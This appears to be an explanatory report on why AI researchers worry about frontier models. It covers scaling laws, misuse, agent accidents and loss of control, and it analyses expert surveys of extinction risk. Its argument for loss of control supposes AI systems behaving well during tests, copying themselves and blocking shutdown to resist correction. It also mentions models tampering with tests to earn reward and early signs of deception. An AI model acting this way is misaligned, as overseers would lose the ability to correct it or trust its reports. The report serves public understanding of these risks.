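# Why AI researchers have grown uneasy about the push for more powerful models

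## What are the more powerful models, and what do researchers fear from them?

Since 2023, a growing number of prominent researchers in machine learning, the field behind today's artificial intelligence (AI), have publicly warned that the systems they are building could escape human control or do irreversible harm. Many of them work for the companies that build those systems. Their warnings mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* defines general-purpose AI as AI that handles many kinds of tasks in many settings, such as producing text, images or audio, so even a very strong chess program does not qualify.

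Frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models, include OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta. The lead among them changes quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 145 at the end of March 2025. OpenAI's o3 passed it with 147 just over two weeks later, and by March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 159.

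### How training turns computing power into ability

Developers build these models in two main stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

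Researchers measure the quality of the predictions with a number called the loss, where lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that really came next, then averaging the results. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 80% after the words "The capital of France is", the loss for that token is 0.22. At 10%, it is 2.30. The model learns such facts without engineers entering them by hand. It picks them up, along with grammar, programming and much else, because they help it predict.

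The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as writing a program, and a person or an automatic check scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes the gap largely to reinforcement learning.

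Scaling means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Its best-known description comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who trained language models of very different sizes at OpenAI and plotted the loss of each. The points fell on a smooth curve, a power law:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. The law holds if the developer chooses a suitable model size and has enough data. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The law summarises measurements, and its discoverers expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero. Three of them, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, now help lead Anthropic.

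The exponent is very small, which makes progress predictable and expensive. To cut the loss by 10%, a developer must multiply computing power by (1/0.9)^20, or about 8.2. Suppose a first training run reaches a loss of 3.00:

| | Loss | Total computing power (first run = 1) | Increase over the previous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 3.00 | 1 | |
| After one 10% cut | 2.70 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| After two | 2.43 | 68 | 59 |
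| After three | 2.19 | 556 | 489 |

If the first run cost $10 million, the fourth would cost about $5.6 billion at the same prices. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). The same essay estimates that GPT-3 took about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under the 2020 law, each of those increases lowers the loss by only 19%.

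Companies pay for this because small changes in loss have gone with large changes in what models can do. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. (OpenAI used its own code as the test text, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.) In terms of probability, typical confidence in the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. A developer could not tell from the loss alone that mathematics would arrive at that point. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This matters to anyone worried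 about dangerous abilities, because developers can forecast the loss of their next model far better than its behaviour.

Better methods also make models more powerful by getting more out of each calculation. Forethought cites estimates that, up to early 2025, these improvements cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports McCandlish's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each to train. That is less than five times Forethought's figure for GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

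Progress has lately sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress in pretraining also sped up in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from then on. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, rather than entering a new era of research. Data from one company are not enough to show which explanation is right.

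### What the models could do by December 2026

The strongest released models in late 2026 included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* reported that in October OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-made solutions to mathematical problems. In November Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Its mathematicians had worked with Claude, and they published about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). By OpenAI's figures, given in the same article, its AI agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in March and 46% in October. The programmer Willison (2026) passed on a tester's account that Astra managed a team of subordinate agents well but, two hours into building a level for a video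 game, stopped to ask which of two obscure file names to use. Anthropic's published data also included three unreleased internal models from August, September and November, and 机器之心 noted that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2.

### Terms that the debate depends on

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations unlike its training. The difficulty starts with how reinforcement learning scores a model's work. If a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, the model can earn the same score by writing a good program or by tampering with the tests.

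*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. No such system exists, but Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks something close to it may be near. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that another year or two of scaling would probably yield "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

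*Automated AI research* means AI systems designing and training their successors. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement if each generation speeds up the next. Part of this work is already routine. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly working on their own next versions, and Amodei says AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. People still direct the research, and how much longer they will need to is among the most disputed questions in the field.

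*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. "Doom" is a looser term. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two researchers who quote the same probability of doom may therefore be forecasting different events.

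### Five separate fears

Public debate tends to run several worries together. They have different causes, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The most familiar fear is misuse, in which an AI system helps someone who wants to do harm. This already happens in cyberattacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing use of AI in real attacks. More than 100 experts contributed to the review under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Transformer's piece *Yoshua Bengio* adds a case from late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly with Chinese state backing, used Anthropic's coding tool. Deepfakes are also a present harm. Biological weapons are a graver worry but remain a forecast. According to the report, AI's growing scientific ability has raised the threat, and Amodei writes that biological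 risks "may soon follow" the cyber ones.

Autonomous agents can cause accidents without anyone intending harm. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt what they do next. An agent is a language model plus a "harness", ordinary software that calls the model in a loop and connects it to tools such as a web browser. A chatbot's mistake is only text until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent may have deleted files before anyone sees the mistake. These accidents already happen. Axios refers to recent cases of agents acting "autonomously and maliciously", although an agent can do damage without malice, by pursuing an ordinary task too persistently. So far people have been able to step in afterwards.

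Loss of control, the point at which people can no longer intervene effectively, is a forecast. The safety report published in February 2026 concluded that the systems of the time could not cause it. According to Axios, AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. AI capabilities keep changing, and the report predates the models released that autumn, so its conclusion may be out of date.

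Concentration of power would be a danger even if alignment succeeded completely. Amodei gives the example of an army of autonomous drones, which would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. He also worries about surveillance systems that piece together every citizen's private life. Bengio told Transformer that companies could use AI to build monopolies and politicians could use it against their opponents, and that the subject gets less attention than it deserves. Most of this is still a forecast, although it requires less new technology than superintelligence.

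Finally, researchers fear job loss, which would come from AI working as intended. Amodei sees a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring losses despite every effort to prevent them, because AI replicates so much of human thinking. Lasting, economy-wide displacement is also a forecast, and Amodei first asks governments to measure what is happening.

These fears differ in their remedies as much as in their causes. Amodei proposes that outside experts test powerful models for cyber risk, biological risk, loss of control and automated research. For job loss, he proposes wage insurance and perhaps a basic income. A researcher can take one of these fears very seriously and think another far-fetched. The rest of the debate is mostly about loss of control, because that fear is the most severe and the hardest to test directly.

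### The basic argument for loss of control

Researchers put the argument in many ways. Most versions share these steps:

1. Developers will build AI systems that are better than people at most intellectual work, including AI research.
2. They will let these systems act as agents, pursuing goals over long periods with little supervision.
3. Training cannot guarantee which goals a system ends up with. It favours behaviour that scores well, and quite different goals can produce the same good scores.
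4. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and gains money, computers and influence. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction.
5. A system far more capable than its overseers could resist successfully, for example by behaving well during tests, copying itself to other machines and blocking attempts to shut it down.
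6. People could therefore lose control permanently, and the future would then depend on goals that nobody chose.

In step 4, the system's resistance is a by-product of its competence, just as a person with almost any ambition has a reason to stay alive and solvent. The argument does not require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

Automated AI research makes several steps worse at once. It could bring step 1 forward by years. An earlier model whose goals nobody had verified would also help design each new one, and people would have less time to notice a problem. Kaplan concludes that, given the uncertainties about alignment, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

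Some steps have more support than others. The scaling record and the results of 2026 make step 1 much easier to believe than it was in 2020, and step 2 already describes a commercial product. Developers themselves acknowledge that the problem in step 3 is unsolved. When Transformer asked Bengio whether researchers would solve alignment before AI transforms society, he said, "I really don't know." Testing is also less reassuring than it once was, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Steps 4 and 5 rest mainly on reasoning about systems that do not yet exist, together with early signs of deception in some current models.

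The conclusion depends on every step, so modest differences in the estimates compound. Someone who gives each of the first five steps an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, would put the conclusion at 33%. At 50% per step, the result is 3%, about a tenth as likely.

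## How many AI researchers are worried, and is the number growing?

AI researchers disagree widely about the danger of AI. In the largest set of surveys on the question, the typical researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5%. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10% or more. Yet when another team asked researchers what worries them most about AI, only 3.4% named existential risk. Both results can be right, because researchers can take a risk seriously and still worry more about something else. It is harder to tell whether worry is growing, because the main series of surveys has no published results newer than October 2023.

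### The chance of extinction, by researchers' own estimates

That series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 waves and compares them with the first, in 2016. In the summer of 2022, the team contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, the year before, and 738 people (17% of those contacted) took part. In October 2023, the team widened the pool to six conferences and journals, emailed about 20,000 researchers and offered $50 for taking part. It received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. The 2016 wave was smaller, with 259 people answering its main question about timing, and had a somewhat higher response rate.

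In 2023 nearly every participant answered one of three versions of a question about extinction. In the basic version, the team asked how likely it was that future AI advances would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version specified humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the third set a limit of 100 years. For a broader question, participants assumed that human-level AI would exist one day and divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the last column comes from Grace and colleagues.

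| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human-level AI turns out "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median is the middle answer, so half the respondents to the basic version gave 5% or more. The mean is three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers.

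The wording of the question clearly affects the answers. Extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind, because loss of control is only one possible cause. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than a different random group asked about AI in general. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. Differences of a few percentage points between questions or surveys therefore mean little.

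Most of these researchers were also hopeful. On the broader question, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Most also did not favor slowing down, despite the risks they saw. When 675 people were asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 5% chose "much slower", 30% chose "somewhat slower", 27% preferred the current speed and 38% wanted faster progress. Fifty-five percent also thought that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

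Respondents agreed much more widely on safety research, which 70% thought society should prioritise more. The alignment problem, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell had described it, was very important or among the most important problems in the field according to 54%. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and almost as many thought it less valuable.

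### What researchers name as their main worry

In a survey published in 2025, a team at University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries one open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control reached 4.0% and existential risk 3.4%, both below hype at 5.1%.

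Some answers were hard to categorize. The coders filed "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under unspecified safety fears, not existential risk. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) A broader count that combines existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment, advanced AI and general safety comes to at most 12% of researchers, since one answer could fall under several categories. About seven in eight named something else.

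A hypothetical AI researcher, Maya, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction and a 90% chance that fake videos will distort an election in her country within a few years. Her extinction estimate would match the median response in the AI Impacts survey. If the London team asked what worried her most, she would say fake videos, and the coders would file her answer under misinformation. Because that question records only a respondent's greatest worry, she would be counted among the 97% who did not name existential risk, even though she still thought there was a 5% chance of extinction.

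When 1,345 of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey rated eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other harm. Manipulation of public opinion came second at 79%.

If Maya's 5% referred entirely to extinction, the expected loss would be 5% of 8 billion people, or 400 million lives, which is far worse than a distorted election. Somebody who took the number literally might be expected to name extinction first. Few researchers do, which suggests that many concede the possibility when prompted but don't regularly worry about it. In 2023, only about 10% of the AI Impacts respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Karanam is therefore right that extinction does not dominate researchers' concerns, but the London results cannot show that researchers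 think it negligible, because nobody asked them how likely it was.

The London survey is also less representative than its size suggests. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own methods, the London survey had a 4% response rate, and its team excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is defending a rival survey, but the low response rate is still a weakness.

### Do the unworried know the arguments?

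In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether researchers who dismiss the risk have come across the arguments for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 replied (10%). Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with eight concepts, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements.

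One of the concepts was "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the fourth step in the argument for loss of control, which concerns self-preservation and resources. According to Field's summary, only 21% had heard of it, but a table in the same paper implies that 37% knew at least a little about it. On either figure, most respondents did not know a central part of the argument. Respondents who were least familiar with such concepts were also the least worried.

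This correlation does not show that learning the arguments makes people worry. Researchers who already worry have more reason to read about the subject, and those who chose safety as a career learn its vocabulary through their work. When people rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. The sample of 111 included only about ten safety researchers, enough to strengthen the correlation but too few to say much about safety researchers in general. Grace and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in a far larger sample. People who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

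Field's other results suggest that researchers don't divide neatly into believers and sceptics. Some 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views if they think the public debate exaggerates a real problem.

### Why the choice of experts matters so much

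Much higher estimates come from people who study AI risk for a living. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see one another's figures and reasons, and may then revise their own. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries went through up to three rounds. The panel thought that if governments and companies carried on as they were, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. It estimated the highest chance, 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, and lowered that to 12% if practical and affordable safeguards were in place.

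These numbers describe much smaller events than extinction, though they sound far more alarming than a 5% chance of it at some unspecified time. "Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democratic norms. A disaster can cause $100 billion in losses without killing anybody. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The 18 probabilities can't be added together, because a single disaster could count under several headings.

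The panel was also unrepresentative of AI researchers. It included policy advisers and governance specialists, all with experience of identifying or addressing AI's harms. Some had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues say volunteers may be unusually concerned. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey.

This selection effect was even stronger in a February 2026 poll of 59 attendees at a summit for leaders in AI safety. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Few people become leaders in AI safety unless they already think the risk is substantial, so the poll largely measures the views that brought them into the work. It also includes only attendees who agreed to share their answers. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, which is useful evidence of disagreement within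 that community, but the poll does not represent machine learning researchers as a whole.

A public audience can be more worried than the specialists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard University event answered nearly the same question that AI Impacts asked. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

An older survey shows most clearly how much the results depend on who is asked, because it put the same question to four groups. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 (31%) replied. They asked how likely human-level AI was to prove "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" for humanity in the long run. The mean answer was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among those from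 a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the 100 most-cited living AI researchers, and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. The overall mean of 18% therefore mostly reflected whom they had invited.

The AI Impacts surveys remain the best available source on what AI researchers in general think, because they invited people from lists of published authors, regardless of their interest in risk. But critics have attacked the surveys on several grounds.

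### Testing the criticisms of the 5% figure

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take an AI survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion.

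Only the broader question about long-run outcomes included that assumption, and its mean was 9%, lower than the 14% to 19% for the three extinction questions. If the assumption were inflating the estimates, the broader question should have produced the higher mean. This is only a partial test, because the extinction questions came at the end, when respondents already had human-level AI in mind. The broader question also required respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered their estimates for the worst one.

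Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Dietterich similarly doubted that many respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, shares some of this caution. She and her colleagues write that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", and AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates. But Grace argues that the surveys still matter because they disprove what people used to claim, that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction. That defence works because the 5% figure is good evidence of what researchers think, though it is weak evidence of how likely extinction is.

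Non-response is a more serious problem, since 85% of the people contacted in 2023 did not take part. The team's invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to reply. This supports Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who suspected that busy senior people would ignore the email, as she had.

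Their absence seems to have made little difference. Respondents from industry and academia had the same median of 5%. Among all participants, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with over 10,000 citations and 48% of those with twenty years or more in their field. Respondents who had given the subject little or no previous thought also had a median of 5%, which is AI Impacts' stronger reply to the suspicion that worried people rushed to take part.

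That reply doesn't address bias in the other direction, since sceptics who dislike the questions, such as Dietterich, may not respond. AI Impacts knows of a few such cases and mentions a very small, informal poll in which these sceptics might have made up about 10% of non-respondents. If that figure is right, all of these sceptics would have put the risk close to zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, then the share giving at least 10% on the basic extinction question would fall from 47% to 43%. A narrow majority would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Many more sceptics would have to have stayed away to overturn the result. In the most extreme case, where every non-respondent puts the risk near zero, the 47% would fall to 7%, but nothing known about the non-respondents makes that plausible.

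People may also write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. They accept that something similar might affect researchers. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would write 0% or 1%, and that this kind of error cannot explain the many answers of 10% and above. The second point is stronger, because a large group of researchers with high estimates remains even if the low estimates are heavily discounted.

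In a 2022 tournament that the same paper describes, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction on other subjects, gave 0.38%. Neither figure counts outcomes in which humans lose power but survive, so both should be lower than those of AI Impacts. That exclusion applies to both groups, so it doesn't explain the eightfold gap between them. Nobody will know for a long time which group was better calibrated.

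Some critics distrust the survey because AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace answers that such funding was easy to get without having to please anyone, and that much of it went on paying respondents to reduce bias. The team registered its analysis plan for 2023 in advance and put the anonymised answers online, so critics can check the analysis themselves.

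Other surveys, using different questions, have also found a sizeable worried minority. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 17% were pessimistic about where AI would end up and 72% were optimistic.

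### Is the worry growing?

AI Impacts asked several questions in almost identical form in all three published waves, which makes it possible to compare them:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
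| Want society to prioritise safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Even odds of human-level AI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Support for safety research rose sharply, almost entirely before 2022, and optimism about the best outcomes halved over the same period. But researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% throughout. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean estimate and the share of more worried researchers both fell, even though OpenAI launched ChatGPT, two widely signed letters about AI's dangers appeared, and public alarm grew a great deal in those months.

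The forecast for human-level AI changed the most. AI Impacts defines this as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The expected date barely moved in the six years to 2022, then came 13 years closer in little more than a year. The date depends heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents in 2023 gave even odds that machines could take over every occupation by 2116, although that question sounds nearly the same. But the shift was probably real, because the team used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, and researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the enlarged sample.

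Older surveys don't show fear rising either. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's 2013 survey gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 8%, close to the 9% of a decade later, although only 29 of them replied. In 2019 another team surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the same two conferences used in the early AI Impacts surveys, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Some researchers were already concerned around 1972, when Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, polled 67 computer scientists about an eventual takeover of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

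The number of worried researchers can grow even if their share of the field stays the same. If the field doubles and the same proportion is worried, twice as many people are available to sign letters or give interviews. Prominent researchers can also change their minds without shifting the median opinion. More public warnings are therefore compatible with little change in the average researcher's opinion, at least up to 2023.

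More recent evidence is thin. AI Impacts ran a fourth wave of its survey in 2024. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked on an online forum for figures more recent than those from 2023, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. They still do not appear to have come out. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November study that asked 241 language models the extinction question, still used the 2023 answers to represent human researchers.

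In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts respondents preferred slower progress. The difference cannot be read as a rise of 15 points or more, because AI Impacts asked about the speed of all AI progress and offered no option to stop. A change in who responds can also shift such a result as much as a change in opinion can. Still, the new figure makes it less likely that opinion has stayed the same.

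Researchers have had reason to reconsider their timelines. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that the 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, Anthropic's mathematicians, working with Claude, proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. The survey question required a solution without further human input, but the respondents as a group still badly underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics.

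Researchers' fear of extinction may not have risen as models became more capable. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought their forecasts of AI progress forward by 13 years, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell. No published survey appears to have repeated the AI Impacts extinction question with a comparable sample since the breakthroughs of 2026. None of the large surveys separates the people who build frontier models from the rest of industry, so it is unknown whether they worry more or less than their colleagues elsewhere.

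## Why did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other leading figures come to worry?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work behind modern AI, went public with their fears in the spring of 2023. Both had known for years about the argument that machines might escape human control, which is older than the field's name. They changed their minds mainly about timing, and now expected the problem to matter sooner.

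### Warnings before 2015

In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and said people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of such ideas, traces the worry back to the writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 wanted every machine destroyed. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which Turing imagined keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought people should feel "greatly humbled" even then.

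In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained how people might lose control of machines. He described a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning, using a strategy the programmer could not foresee. Machines also work faster than people can follow, so an operator may realize too late that one should have been switched off. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He advised people to be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the purpose they really want.

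The British mathematician I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion, an early form of recursive self-improvement. He wrote that the first machine able to start one would be the last invention that people need ever make. According to Gizmodo, writers who quote this line often drop the condition at its end, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also leave out Good's opening claim that human survival depended on building the machine soon. By 1970 he doubted that an off switch would be enough. Muehlhauser recounts Good's suggestion that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

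Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, developed these ideas in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that even a system built only to win a game might gather resources and prevent anyone from turning it off. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) illustrates the point with Eurisko, a program from 1981 that learned a naval war game. It fielded thousands of small, immobile ships, mostly to absorb enemy fire, and easily beat its human opponents. They had the rules changed, but it won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. Bostrom also warned that progress might look slow until very late. Going from a dull human mind to a brilliant one could take very little extra engineering, so a machine might pass both with little warning.

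### Why most researchers set the warnings aside

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google before moving to the Chinese company Baidu, told Splinter that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars (*The case against killer robots*). Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about them yet. Ng saw no path from existing software to human-level AI. He argued that human learning had to work very differently, because translation programs had read far more English and Chinese than anyone could in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. He repeated the Mars comparison at a conference in March 2016, but took the threat to jobs seriously (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

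Ng's comparison is about priorities and does not identify a mistake in Wiener's or Good's reasoning. It works only if dangerous AI is very far away. Other sceptics also relied on timing. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told The New Yorker that AI was "eons away". The researcher Oren Etzioni accepted that the field would one day face Bostrom's questions, but said, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years.

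Experts had reason to think powerful AI was far off, since the field had a long record of broken promises and its successes were narrow. But they could also be much too pessimistic. The MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that it would take at least twenty years of basic research before a machine could describe what was in a picture. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs, though Poggio replied that it did not understand what it saw. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, liked to remind colleagues of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

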